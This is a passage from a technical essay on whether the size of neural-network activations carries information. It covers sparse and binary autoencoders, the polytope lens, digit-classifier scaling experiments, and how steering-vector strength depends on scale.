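The last term, called the L1 penalty, increases the loss in proportion to each feature's activation, which pushes training toward rebuilding x from a few features.

### How shrinking a feature avoids the penalty

An SAE is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so each feature allows the compensated rescaling described in the first section. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 and a decoder vector of length 1. Dividing its encoder weights and bias by 100 and multiplying its decoder vector by 100 changes the activation to 0.04 and the length to 100. The feature still adds the same vector to the reconstruction, but its L1 penalty falls from 4λ to 0.04λ. A larger factor lowers the penalty further, so the loss has no minimum. Once the penalty is close to zero, it no longer pushes the SAE to use few features.

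The usual remedy is to keep every decoder vector at length 1 during training. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, whose binary features come later in this section, credit the rule to Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) instead let the lengths vary and weighted each activation by the length of its decoder vector d_i:

penalty = λ Σ_i h_i ‖d_i‖.

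Rescaling by s turns h_i into s h_i and ‖d_i‖ into ‖d_i‖/s, so s cancels in the weighted penalty. Any SAE can be rescaled to have decoder vectors of length 1, and its ordinary L1 penalty then equals the weighted penalty it had before. The two remedies therefore have the same best solutions and can differ only in the path that training takes.

A top-k SAE has no sparsity penalty and instead keeps the k largest activations for each input, setting the rest to zero. A feature's scale matters here because a feature that shrinks may drop out of the top k, which changes the reconstruction. A gated SAE computes separately whether a feature is on and how strong it is. In a replication published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers let decoder lengths vary in a gated SAE but not in a top-k SAE.

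### What the remedies leave in place

Both remedies prevent arbitrary rescaling, but the L1 penalty still makes activations too small, as Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues point out. Suppose x is a times a single decoder vector of length 1. The loss is then (a − h)² + λh, which is smallest at

h = a − λ/2,

or at zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 2, a true activation of 10 becomes 9, one of 2 becomes 1, and one of 1 disappears. Jermyn and colleagues tried a penalty that rises as steeply as L1 near zero and then levels off, so that strong activations have no incentive to shrink.

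The strength of the penalty also depends on the scale of the layer. If every input is multiplied by c, the squared error grows by c² but the L1 penalty only by c, which is equivalent to dividing λ by c. The forum post *normalizing sparse autoencoders* reports that the number of active features was inconsistent across layers when SAEs were trained on several layers at once. Under the squared-error loss above, the activation shrinks by λ/2 at any scale, so small activations lose a larger share, contrary to the post's expectation that shrinkage would be worst for inputs with large norms.

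Features with large typical values also fill lists of the strongest features for a token. This happens even when decoder vectors have length 1, which makes activations comparable because each one equals the length of the vector the feature adds to the reconstruction. Suppose feature F is always on, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 1, while feature G has an activation of 5 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the others. F outranks G on practically every token. After standardisation, G has a value of about 9.9 whenever it fires, and F is usually between −2 and 2. The raw list shows which features contribute most to the reconstruction, but it is a poor guide to what distinguishes one token from another.

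### The Binary Autoencoder

A feature that can only be 0 or 1 cannot shrink to avoid a penalty, and it cannot rank higher just because its activations are typically larger. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman proposed a forerunner of this idea, codebook features, in 2023. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes them as sparse binary bottlenecks added to the model through fine-tuning. The model turns on the k codes with the highest cosine similarity to the layer's activation vector, so neither the vector's length nor a code's length affects the choice.

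Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, leave the language model unchanged and train a separate autoencoder on its residual stream. For an activation vector x, the Binary Autoencoder (BAE) computes

x̂ = Γ(x W_in) W_out + b,

where Γ replaces each number by 1 if it is zero or more and by 0 if it is negative. There are four times as many bits as coordinates of x.

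The loss combines the length of the reconstruction error, an entropy penalty and a covariance penalty. The entropy penalty is proportional to −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, where p_i is the share of a batch of inputs for which bit i is on. It depends on how often each bit fires across many inputs, whereas an L1 penalty is computed separately for each input. The covariance penalty applies to each pair of different bits. Two bits that always fire together carry no more information than one, and if all the bits were independent, the sum of their entropies would be the entropy of the whole code.

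The entropy penalty, as printed, includes only the first of the two terms in the earlier formula for the entropy of a bit. It is 0.33 for a bit that is on for 10% of inputs and 0.14 for one that is on for 90%, whereas the full formula gives 0.47 for both. The software may use the full formula, because Cho and colleagues estimated an entropy of about r when they tested the BAE on artificial data made from r random on-or-off coefficients. With one bit per coefficient, the printed formula would give r/2. Both versions give a penalty of zero for a bit that is always on.

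The step function is flat everywhere except at zero, so its gradient can't be used to train W_in. Cho and colleagues keep the step when computing the output but substitute the slope of the logistic function when computing gradients. This slope is 0.25 at zero and about 0.007 at 5. Multiplying a bit's incoming weights by 10 never changes the bit, but it can make these substitute gradients much smaller, so training still depends on the scale of the incoming weights.

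### Why the bits ignore the length of the activation vector

The BAE's step has no bias, so its bits have a threshold at zero. Multiplying the whole activation vector by a positive number c multiplies every sum in x W_in by c and, as with the zero-threshold codes described earlier, leaves every bit the same:

Γ(c x W_in) = Γ(x W_in).

With a bias β, the condition for a bit would be c(w·x) + β ≥ 0, and the sign could change with c.

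This invariance holds only when every coordinate is scaled by the same positive factor. For example, a bit with incoming weights (1, −1) is off for the vector (2, 3) because the weighted sum is −1. Doubling both coordinates leaves the bit off, but doubling only the first raises the sum to 1 and turns the bit on.

The decoder receives only the bits, so x and 2x also have the same reconstruction, and the average error over the two is at least half the length of x. Cho and colleagues suggest that a BAE can distinguish features that share a direction but differ in distance. This is possible if distance is measured from a point other than the origin, such as the average activation vector, but not if it is measured from the origin. For example, if the average is (3, 0), then (3, 1) and (3, 5) lie in the same direction from it, but a bit with weights (1, −1) is on for the first and off for the second.

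### Burstiness

Cho and colleagues want to list the strongest features for each token, but bits don't vary in strength, so they compute a burstiness score, log₂|h − p|, where h is the bit's value on the token and p is its average over many tokens.

| Share of tokens with the bit on | Burstiness when on | Burstiness when off |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.01 | −6.64 |
| 90% | −3.32 | −0.15 |
| 100% | −∞ | never off |

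The score is highest when the bit has an unusual value. Cho and colleagues prove that it ranks bits by the information in their values. Whether a bit is on or off, the probability of its observed value is 1 − |h − p|, so a value further from the average is less probable and more informative.

A bit that is on for most tokens therefore counts as strongly active when it is off. Burstiness also ignores the bit's decoder vector, so a rare bit that barely changes the reconstruction can outrank a more common one that changes it a lot. One could correct for this by multiplying |h − p| by the decoder vector's length. Multiplying burstiness itself by that length would not be sensible, because the scores are negative.

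### How many interpretable features the BAE finds

Cho and colleagues trained BAEs and several kinds of SAE on about 6.6 million activation vectors from Llama 3.2-1B, and tested one layer of the 3B model. For each token in a separate set of texts, they recorded the ten features with the highest activation or burstiness. They then used GPT-4.1 to describe what some of a feature's tokens had in common, and to judge whether the description fitted other tokens of the same feature. The score is the share of these other tokens that fitted. The table gives the number of features with a score above zero and, in brackets, the mean score of all features recorded often enough to be tested.

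| Layer | ReLU SAE | Same SAE, standardised | Top-k SAE | Gated SAE | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 5 | 1,251 (0.294) | 367 (0.269) | 2,763 (0.445) | 6 (0.294) | 2,449 (0.439) |
| 1B, layer 9 | 1,274 (0.254) | 2,190 (0.294) | 2,542 (0.461) | 80 (0.596) | 3,624 (0.394) |
| 1B, layer 11 | 1,380 (0.260) | 482 (0.278) | 2,684 (0.452) | 1,026 (0.557) | 4,140 (0.382) |
| 1B, layer 14 | 1,600 (0.217) | 2,661 (0.274) | 2,004 (0.418) | 2,250 (0.435) | 3,971 (0.323) |
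| 3B, layer 20 | 1,289 (0.312) | 1,451 (0.294) | 2,508 (0.425) | 3,580 (0.437) | 6,805 (0.348) |

The BAE had the largest number of interpretable features in four of the five layers, but its mean score was below that of the top-k SAE in all five. Cho and colleagues attribute the lower scores to features that are real but hard to put into words, such as one for tokens ending in "em". Keeping only the 3,500 best BAE features raises the mean at layer 11 to 0.574. However, they did not remove low-scoring features from the other methods, so this does not show that the BAE is better.

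The standardised column is the cleanest test of scale because it uses the same trained SAE and changes only the choice of the top ten. Standardising increased the number of interpretable features in three layers and cut it by about two thirds in the other two. The mean score rose in three layers and fell in two, though it rose in four with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini as judge. Large typical values therefore affect which features a researcher sees, but removing them does not reliably make those features more interpretable. One possible reason is that standardising can push rare, tiny activations to the top of the list, as described earlier for nearly silent units.

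Scale may also explain the odd results of the gated SAE, which turns a feature on only if its activation exceeds a fixed threshold of 0.5. The number of features that appeared often enough to test rose from 17 in layer 5 to 100 in layer 9, 1,226 in layer 11 and 2,948 in layer 14. Activation vectors usually grow from layer to layer as each block adds to the residual stream, so a threshold of 0.5 is probably much harder to reach in layer 5 than in layer 14.

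The ReLU SAE is a weak baseline. Its L1 penalty has a weight of only 10⁻⁷, and its description mentions no constraint on decoder length, so little pushed it towards sparse features. It reconstructed layer 14 with about a thousandth of the BAE's error, perhaps because it could use many features at once. The top-k SAE, which allows 15 features per token, is a fairer comparison. The BAE's error was about 1.3 to 2 times that of the top-k SAE.

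Cho and colleagues also report that the BAE's decoder vectors are more diverse. They measure diversity by the largest variance of these vectors along any direction, which in layer 11 was 19.32 for the BAE and 0.18 for the top-k SAE. This measure depends on scale, since making all the decoder vectors ten times as long multiplies it by 100 without making them more diverse. A BAE needs long decoder vectors because its activations cannot exceed 1, whereas an SAE can combine short vectors with large activations. Even at equal lengths, a high variance along one direction could mean the vectors are nearly parallel or opposite.

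A steering test is more relevant to what the features do. Cho and colleagues compared prompts that contained eight solved examples with prompts that contained none, kept the 256 features whose mean activation differed most, and decoded the differences into a vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations improved its judgements of film reviews when the prompt had no examples, and the BAE's vector helped more than the SAEs' vectors. The choice of the 256 features depends on their scale in an SAE, but only on how often they fire in a BAE. The test covers one layer and one task.

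Combining several bits into one number before decoding recovers some of the information lost in binarising. In layer 11, with the same number of decoder vectors, two bits per feature lowered the reconstruction error by 30% and four bits by 40%. The number of testable features fell from 5,464 with one bit to 2,841 with four, and the mean score from GPT-4.1-mini rose slightly, from 0.360 to 0.376. Cho and colleagues suggest that a strictly binary code splits a continuous feature into several on-or-off ones, and that extra bits merge them again. If so, part of the BAE's lead in the number of features comes from this splitting.

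### Binary sparse coding

Quirke and colleagues binarised features for a different reason. Many SAE features have a clear meaning only when they are strongly active. One feature fired inside Python docstrings in the top 70% of its activation range, but in many kinds of text at lower activations. The exact strength of an SAE's features might carry uninterpretable information, and on-or-off features rule this out.

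The method adds one step to a top-k coder. The encoder scores every feature, keeps the k highest scores, and sets the positive ones among them to 1. As in the BAE, training uses a smooth substitute for the gradient of this last step. Most of the experiments use skip-transcoders, which predict the output of a model's feedforward layer from its input and have an extra linear path from input to output.

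The encoder has a bias, so the code can change when the input is multiplied by a positive number. Suppose only the higher-scoring of two features can be on, and their scores are u + 3 and 2u for an input u. The first feature is on at u = 1, where the scores are 4 and 2, but the second is on at u = 10, where they are 13 and 20.

Quirke and colleagues measured interpretability by having a language model write an explanation of each feature from examples, then classify new examples as activating or not. The model classified whole passages in the "detection" test and highlighted tokens in the "fuzzing" test. The F1 score combines the share of predicted activations that are correct with the share of real activations that the model identifies.

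On SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, binary coders matched or beat continuous ones in every layer and for every k when all features counted equally in the fuzzing test. When features were weighted by how often they fired, the binary coders were often slightly worse. The two averages can differ greatly because the plain average describes a typical feature, while the weighted one describes a typical moment of activity. For example, if 99 features each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and one feature fires on 50% of tokens and scores 0.5, the plain average is 0.90 but the weighted average is 0.57.

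The weighted scores fell because binarising created features that fired very often. In layer 9, the most frequent binary feature was on for more than half of all tokens and had no recognisable meaning, whereas no continuous feature was on for more than 10%. Replacing the original layer with a binary coder also increased the model's prediction loss more than replacing it with a continuous one. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information once stored in weak activations moved into these frequent features. They do not recommend binary coders for most purposes.

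Their results for SmolLM2-1.7B are more favourable. Binary skip-transcoders scored higher even with frequency weighting, by 0.801 to 0.658 for fuzzing and 0.702 to 0.670 for detection. These results come from a single training run, while those for the smaller model average three, so they are only weak evidence that the problem eases in larger models.

The binary coders also did well in sparse probing, which trains a classifier to recognise a concept from a few features. The table gives the scores on the smaller model. GroupMax is a variant that divides the features into k groups and turns on the highest-scoring feature in each.

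| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Binary, GroupMax | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

Both before and after fine-tuning, the plain binary coder did worse than the continuous one in layer 0 and better in the other three layers. These scores do not fit Quirke and colleagues' statement that binary coders did worse before fine-tuning and better afterwards. On-or-off features seem to lose little when the task is to recognise a concept from a few features, and they may help, although some of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs.

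High interpretability scores should also be read with some caution. One binary feature, described as firing on "search" and related words, had perfect scores even though it stayed off for some occurrences of those words. The scores missed this because the non-activating test passages were random, so few of them contained the word. Interpretability was also mostly unrelated to importance. Quirke and colleagues sorted a binary transcoder's features by score into groups with equal total firing, then silenced each group. Nearly all the groups had the same effect on the loss, except for two with very high scores, which had a larger effect.

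### Why the two studies disagree about frequent features

Cho and colleagues report that binarising removes features that are active on a large share of inputs, while Quirke and colleagues report that it creates them. Neither group tested the other's method, so any explanation of the disagreement is an inference.

During training, Quirke and colleagues allow only the top k features to be on for each token, but they do not penalise a feature for being in the top k on every token. Cho and colleagues instead penalise a bit's entropy over the whole batch, which discourages the bit from being on for half of the inputs but not from being always on.

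The two studies may also count different things. Quirke and colleagues count how often a feature is on. In Cho and colleagues' interpretability test, a feature counts as active on a token if its burstiness is among the ten highest. A bit that is on for 90% of tokens scores −3.32 when it is on, so it can count as active only on the other 10%, unless fewer than ten bits score higher. A bit that is always on never counts as active. If Cho and colleagues' frequency plots follow the same rule, a BAE could contain many bits that are on for most tokens and still appear to have no frequent features. Counting how often each raw bit of a trained BAE is on would settle this.

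The comparisons also start from different baselines. The ReLU SAE of Cho and colleagues already had frequent features, probably because of its weak penalty, which left room for a binary code to improve on it. The continuous top-k coder of Quirke and colleagues had no features with a frequency above 10%.

Binarising a top-k coder may itself encourage frequent features. In a binary coder, a feature adds the same vector to the output however high its encoder score is, whereas in a continuous coder a very high score adds a large vector unless the feature's decoder vector is short. A feature in a binary coder can therefore score high enough to be selected on most tokens without adding a larger vector, and so contribute something close to a constant.

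### Binarising a model's own units

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, binarised the units of a model directly, without an autoencoder. They trained small transformers on Python code with most weights fixed at zero, leaving as few as about one in 1,000 non-zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 when all other activations were replaced with their means. A circuit's parts, or nodes, include neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream.

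They then tested whether each node in a circuit could work with only two values. An explanation that treats a node as "on when the string began with a double quote" accounts for the node fully only if the exact size of its activation doesn't matter. The procedure has three steps:

1. Try thresholds one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way from the node's lowest to its highest activation. For each threshold, take the mean of the activations below it as the low value ℓ and the mean of those above it as the high value r. Keep the pair that harms performance least.
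2. Replace the node's activation by a mixture of the original activation and a smooth step between ℓ and r, and train.
3. Gradually make the step sharper and remove the original activation from the mixture, until the node outputs ℓ below the midpoint (ℓ + r)/2 and r above it.

ℓ and r are on the node's own scale, so at the start of training the result does not depend on an arbitrary scale factor. In the two-unit network, b has activations 10, 0, 20 and 5. A threshold of 15 gives the smallest squared error of the three, with ℓ = 5 and r = 20. The outputs change from 3, 4, 2 and 6.5 to 2.5, 4.5, 2 and 6.5. If we first divide b by 20 and raise its outgoing weight to 2, ℓ and r become 0.25 and 1, and the outputs are the same.

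Gao and colleagues found that circuits for many tasks could be binarised, although the results were very noisy. Among models with the same number of non-zero weights, those with more total weights tended to have circuits with lower loss after binarising. Among models with the same total number of weights, sparser models had smaller circuits, but these were generally harder to binarise. The parts of a small circuit are therefore not necessarily just on or off. One explanation, which Gao and colleagues do not test, is that a node with few connections has to carry more information in the size of its activation because it cannot spread that information across other nodes.

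Some nodes that could not be binarised were still understandable. One took three distinct values, depending on whether the code was outside any list, inside a list, or inside a nested list.

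## When does the size of an activation carry information?

A single bit cannot represent the three distinct values of a node such as the one for nested lists, so the size of that node's activation matters. The size of an activation is partly arbitrary, as the first section showed, because compensated rescaling changes the unit of measurement, like switching from metres to feet. But within one fixed network, every input is measured on the same scale, and a difference in activation size between two inputs can change the output.

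### Inputs with the same code

In the two-unit network, x1 and x4 have the same binary code, 11, but their outputs are 3 and 6.5. This difference comes from the sizes of the activations, which the code omits. Unit b's activation is twice as large on x1 as on x4, and compensated rescaling does not change this ratio.

One can test how much the size of a unit's activation matters by replacing the activation, on each input that turns the unit on, with its average over all such inputs. This average is 2 for a and 11.67 for b.

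| Input | Code | Output | Sizes of a averaged | Sizes of b averaged | Both averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 11 | 3 | 5 | 3.17 | 5.17 |
| x2 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| x3 | 01 | 2 | 2 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| x4 | 11 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 7.17 | 5.17 |

Replacing a with its average changes two outputs by 2 and reverses the order of x1 and x4. Replacing b with its average changes no output by more than 0.83, although b varies far more than a. The result does not depend on the unit of measurement, because the average scales with the activations.

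### The polytope lens

Many researchers assume that an activation vector's direction represents a concept and its length represents something like intensity or certainty. If so, making the vector longer should not change which concept it represents. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) tested this on InceptionV1, an image classifier, using uncompensated scaling, which multiplies all the activations in a hidden layer by the same factor and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

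When Black and colleagues scaled up a network's activation vectors, the predicted class changed even though the vectors' direction stayed the same. For example, scaling up the activations for a picture of a cougar made the network classify it as a cheetah. The new class was often, but not always, related to the old one. They conclude that a direction keeps its meaning only over some range of sizes, which they call a "distribution of validity".

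They attribute the change to units in later layers that switch on or off. Suppose the two-unit network had another unit, g = ReLU(2a + 0.1b − 5). On x1, 2a + 0.1b is 3, which is less than 5, so g is off. Doubling a and b raises the sum to 6 and turns g on.

This example depends on the constant −5. If a ReLU network has no constants after the scaled layer, all later activations grow by the same factor, so no unit switches on or off and the top class stays the same, as in the classifier without biases discussed earlier. The constants, more than the nonlinearity by itself, give the network a fixed scale against which an activation can be large or small.

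The "polytopes" of the title are the linear regions described in the section on binary codes. Black and colleagues predicted that these regions would mark the range over which a direction keeps its meaning, and that the class would change where a scaled vector crosses many boundaries. The evidence only partly supported this, since the boundaries seem to mark the lower end of the range but not the upper end. In one early layer, boundaries were densest about halfway between the original vector and zero, and they became sparser as the vector grew. Yet the class often changed at large sizes, where there were few boundaries.

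The same peak appeared when they scaled random noise, but not in an untrained network. Black and colleagues were unsure why, and suggest that it has to do with the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. The constants offer another possible explanation. A unit in the next layer with weights w and bias β switches when the vector h has been multiplied by

s = −β / (w·h),

which is close to zero if the bias is small compared with the weighted sum. If all the constants are zero, as they often are before training, no unit switches at any positive s.

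Binary codes can also retain more information about size when they include more units. Adding the bit for g separates x1 and x4, whose codes become 110 and 111, because g is on only when 2a + 0.1b exceeds 5. Each further unit adds another such condition. Black and colleagues point out that a code spanning many layers confines the activations to a small region, and so keeps much of the information about their size. When they grouped tokens in GPT-2 by code, many groups had a recognisable theme. One early group contained "http" and "https".

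They also found directions in GPT-2 that mostly kept one meaning across many regions, so their evidence limits the view that concepts are directions but does not refute it.

### Does normalisation favour directions?

In an online discussion of the work, one reader objected that training should favour meaningful directions over meaningful regions, because transformers normalise the residual stream every time a layer reads from it. Normalising changes only a vector's length, so it does no harm if concepts are directions, but it could move a vector into the wrong region if concepts are regions. The scaling factor also depends on everything else the model currently represents, so it would be hard for the model to control.

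The researchers replied that this seemed reasonable, and that a network can have both. If every boundary passed through the origin, each region would extend outwards without limit and so amount to a set of directions. But each layer is still nonlinear after normalisation, they said, so an explanation probably has to account for the boundaries too. They had not studied the question closely and did not know how strong the pressure towards directions was. The reader answered that the directions view assumes only that directions are interpretable before and after each nonlinear step, so it does not require the layers to be linear.

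The reader also suggested how a model could preserve size despite normalisation. GPT-2 seems to have one very large direction in its residual stream, which could serve as a reference. For example, RMSNorm maps the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) to the same vector. If we append a constant 12 to each, RMSNorm turns them into about (0.40, 0.53, 1.60) and (0.67, 0.89, 1.33). The first coordinate is now a quarter of the last in the first vector and half of it in the second, so later layers can respond differently to the two. It is a conjecture that GPT-2 uses its large direction this way.

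### Scaling a digit classifier

A later experiment seemed to show that networks hardly use the size of their activations. In *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics*, Oursland (2024) trained classifiers of handwritten digits with one hidden layer, made up of either ReLU units or units that output the absolute value of their weighted sum. Oursland then froze each network and altered the hidden units' weighted sums by multiplying them all by the same factor, capping each unit at a share of its maximum, or shifting each unit by a share of its range. The shift also rescaled the unit to keep its largest values roughly in place. The table gives some of the accuracies on the training images, averaged over 20 runs.

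| Change | ReLU | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.33% | 99.99% |
| Multiplied by 10 | 98.33% | 99.99% |
| Multiplied by 0.1 | 98.10% | 99.98% |
| Multiplied by 0.01 | 75.33% | 94.76% |
| Capped at 50% of the maximum | 98.14% | 99.60% |
| Capped at 10% of the maximum | 87.56% | 71.05% |
| Shifted up by 10% of the range | 96.31% | 81.40% |
| Shifted up by 25% of the range | 81.60% | 23.43% |

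The networks tolerated a great deal of scaling but were sensitive to shifts. Oursland concludes that a unit measures an input's distance from a boundary, and that the usual reading of large activations as strong evidence for a feature is wrong. But Oursland doubts how much the scaling results prove, because the final softmax step, which turns class scores into probabilities, might hide the effect of scaling. Also, without an agreed definition of an "intensity" feature, no experiment can rule such features out.

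Softmax cannot explain the stable accuracy, because it never changes which class has the highest score. The algebra of the network can. ReLU and the absolute value are both positively homogeneous, so multiplying the hidden layer by c gives the class scores

c·Vh + β,

where V holds the output weights and β the output biases. The class with the highest score is the same as for Vh + β/c. Multiplying by 10 therefore only makes the output biases count for a tenth as much, and multiplying by 0.01 makes them count a hundred times as much. Since every activation changes by the same factor, all the ratios between activations and between inputs stay intact. The test reveals how large the output biases are, and almost nothing about whether the network uses graded activations.

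Capping is more informative, because it erases differences among the larger activations. Capping the ReLU units at half of their maximum lowered accuracy by only 0.19 percentage points, so differences above that level hardly mattered. Capping at 10% lowered it by 10.8 points. A 10% cap cannot shrink any activation by more than a factor of ten, and shrinking all of them by that factor reduced accuracy by only 0.23 points, so most of the loss probably comes from the erased differences. The digit classifier therefore used the graded sizes of its activations. Its sensitivity to shifts is consistent with this, since a shift changes both the point where a unit switches on and the ratios between its activations.

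### Length and direction in language models

Oursland's scaling and shifting also differed in how far they moved the activations, which makes their effects hard to compare. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, controlled for this in Pythia-410M, a small language model. They changed either the length or the direction of a residual stream vector, moving it the same Euclidean distance in both cases. The vectors were typically 15 to 25 long. Moving a vector of length 20 by a distance of 5 means making it a quarter longer or shorter, or rotating it by about 14 degrees in a random direction.

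They applied the changes at every token in eight middle layers, then measured the prediction loss and how often the model preferred sentences with the correct verb form, as in "the dogs run". Before the changes, the loss was 4.107 and the accuracy on verb forms was 89.5%.

| Distance moved | Added loss, length | Added loss, direction | Verb accuracy, length | Verb accuracy, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
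| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | not given | not given |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 56.0% | 77.1% |

Changing an activation's direction affected the loss far more than changing its length, especially when the changes were small. Normalisation probably explains much of this, because it keeps the next block's input almost the same when only the length changes. Larger changes in length still raised the loss considerably, so length matters in this model too.

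The result for verbs is the opposite and is harder to interpret. Changing direction by a distance of 5 raised perplexity from about 61 to about 2,600, yet the model chose the correct verb form almost as often as before. Vardhan and Teja infer that direction and length have partly separate roles, with length more important for fine grammatical judgements. Alternatively, a random rotation may rarely affect the few directions that encode whether a noun is singular or plural, while a change of length affects every direction. The test used only 200 pairs of sentences, and Vardhan and Teja found different patterns in models with RMSNorm.

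Scaling selected activation vectors can change a model's answer to a particular prompt. In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) kept the weights of GPT-2 models fixed and learned one multiplier for each chosen activation vector. In one task, the prompt states that the capital of Germany is Paris and then asks for the capital. The multipliers could push the model towards either "Berlin" or "Paris", and overall they worked about as well as adding learned vectors. For a 19-token prompt in the largest GPT-2, the method learns 912 multipliers, one per layer and token, while adding vectors requires learning 1,459,200 numbers. Multipliers can be negative, so some of these interventions may reverse a vector as well as resize it.

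Normalisation does not cancel such changes, because it acts on the sum of all the layers' contributions. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* expresses this as a formula for the model's output scores:

scores = Σ_i W_out (s ⊙ z_i),

where z_i is one contribution to the residual stream, W_out the output weights, and s the scaling from the final RMSNorm, which multiplies each coordinate and is the same for all contributions. Suppose two layers contribute (3, 0) and (0, 4). RMSNorm turns their sum into about (0.85, 1.13), and doubling both contributions changes nothing. Doubling only the first gives about (1.18, 0.78), so the first coordinate is now the larger. The size of a contribution therefore carries information relative to the other contributions at the same token.

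### The strength of a steering vector

Size is also relative in steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a multiple of a vector v to its activations h. The result is h + αv, where α is the strength. To obtain v, researchers often take the average activations on texts with some trait, such as formality, and subtract the average on texts without it.

The strength α of a steering intervention is meaningful only relative to the length of the steering vector v. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) point out in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that v and cv have the same effects except for a rescaling of α. For example, doubling the vector's length and halving the strength leaves the intervention unchanged.

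The vector must also change with the activations. If an invertible matrix A turns h into Ah, and A⁻¹ compensates in the next layer's weights W, then

WA⁻¹(Ah + αAv) = W(h + αv).

The steered networks agree only if v becomes Av. (In a real model, A has to be a change that the architecture allows, such as a positive factor for each unit in a ReLU layer.)

Suppose we want to steer the two-unit network towards dogs, where x1 and x3 are dogs and x2 and x4 are cats. The difference in average activations is v = (−2, 12.5). Adding v at strength 1 changes the output by 2 × (−2) + 0.1 × 12.5 = −2.75. If we divide b by 20 and raise its outgoing weight to 2, the vector must become (−2, 0.625), which again changes the output by −2.75. Adding the old vector would change the output by +21, in the opposite direction.

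Recomputing v from the rescaled network's activations gives the right vector, as long as its length is not then changed. Many people instead scale steering vectors to length 1 and then choose a strength. At a strength of 5, the length-1 vector changes the output by −1.09 in the original network and by −6.56 in the rescaled one. Strength has a more stable meaning with an unscaled difference in averages, because a strength of 1 always moves the activations by the average difference between the two sets of texts.

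Steering strengths are also hard to compare across layers. *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that activations in the residual stream grow with depth in models that normalise before each block. If the blocks' outputs were unrelated and all of length 1, their sum would have a length of about 2 after 4 outputs and 8 after 64. A steering vector of length 2 would be about as long as the stream after 4 outputs and about a quarter as long after 64. The model in the report avoids this growth by dividing the sum by the square root of the number of outputs, so the same steering vector would have a different relative size in that model.

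Venkatesh and Kurapath also claim that behaviour cannot be used to identify which direction represents a trait, because many directions steer equally well. They added random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to their steering vectors in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and classifiers detected little change in the traits at strengths up to 3. But they left the steering vectors at their natural length. If that length was much greater than 1, the added vectors may have been too short to have much effect.

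In a second test, the perpendicular vector was as long as v. For formality in Qwen, adding it moved the next-token scores by 40.9, nearly as far as steering with v had moved them (43.7). Replacing v with a random vector of equal length moved the scores further still. Length alone predicts this result, which Venkatesh and Kurapath stress. Replacing v with a perpendicular vector of equal length is a change √2 times as large as adding that vector to v, so adding should move the scores about 0.71 times as far as replacing. The ratос in Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73. In Llama they were between 0.47 and 0.68, which length does not fully explain. The scaling argument is algebraic and does not depend on these experiments.

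### Graded quantities

Some quantities have more than two values that matter, such as the number of open brackets in a piece of code. Suppose b represents this number, and its activation increases by 5 for each open bracket.

| Input | Open brackets | b | b ÷ 20 | Bit | Position, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x4 | 1 | 5 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| x1 | 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
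| x3 | 4 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

A model that has to close all the brackets needs the number of open brackets. The bit only shows whether any are open. The ranking shows which input has more, but not how many more, so the step from 2 brackets to 4 looks the same as the step from 1 to 2. An input with 5 brackets would rank at the top if added to these four, and so would an input with 500.

Dividing each activation by a reference value from the same unit removes the arbitrary scale and keeps the count. If one open bracket produces an activation of 0.25, an activation of 1 means four open brackets, and rescaling the unit doesn't change that ratio. Ranking also removes the scale, but it loses the count, because counts of 1, 2 and 4 have the same ranks as their squares, 1, 4 and 16.

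Intensity is less clear-cut because it often has no natural unit of measurement. If a unit in the network responds to anger, ranking reviews by its activation may be enough to find the angriest ones. The ranking cannot show whether the top review is furious or only slightly irritated, since a mild complaint would rank first among neutral texts. An activation twice as large also doesn't necessarily mean twice as much anger. One would have to compare activations with human ratings to find out how the two are related.

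Several bits together can express a graded quantity. Thresholds at 0, 7 and 15 give b the codes 000, 100, 110 and 111 for 0, 1, 2 and 4 brackets. Several units with different biases can do the same in a network, so a whole layer's code may preserve a number that no single bit does. Cho and colleagues' autoencoder is consistent with this, since its reconstruction error fell when each feature had more than one bit. However, all values above the highest threshold get the same code, so these thresholds don't distinguish 4 brackets from 8.

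A unit's activation can hold a perfect count of open brackets without the count affecting the output. If later layers respond only to whether any bracket is open, replacing every positive activation of b with the same value would not change the output. Being able to read a number from an activation therefore shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, one can apply the averaging test from the two-unit example.
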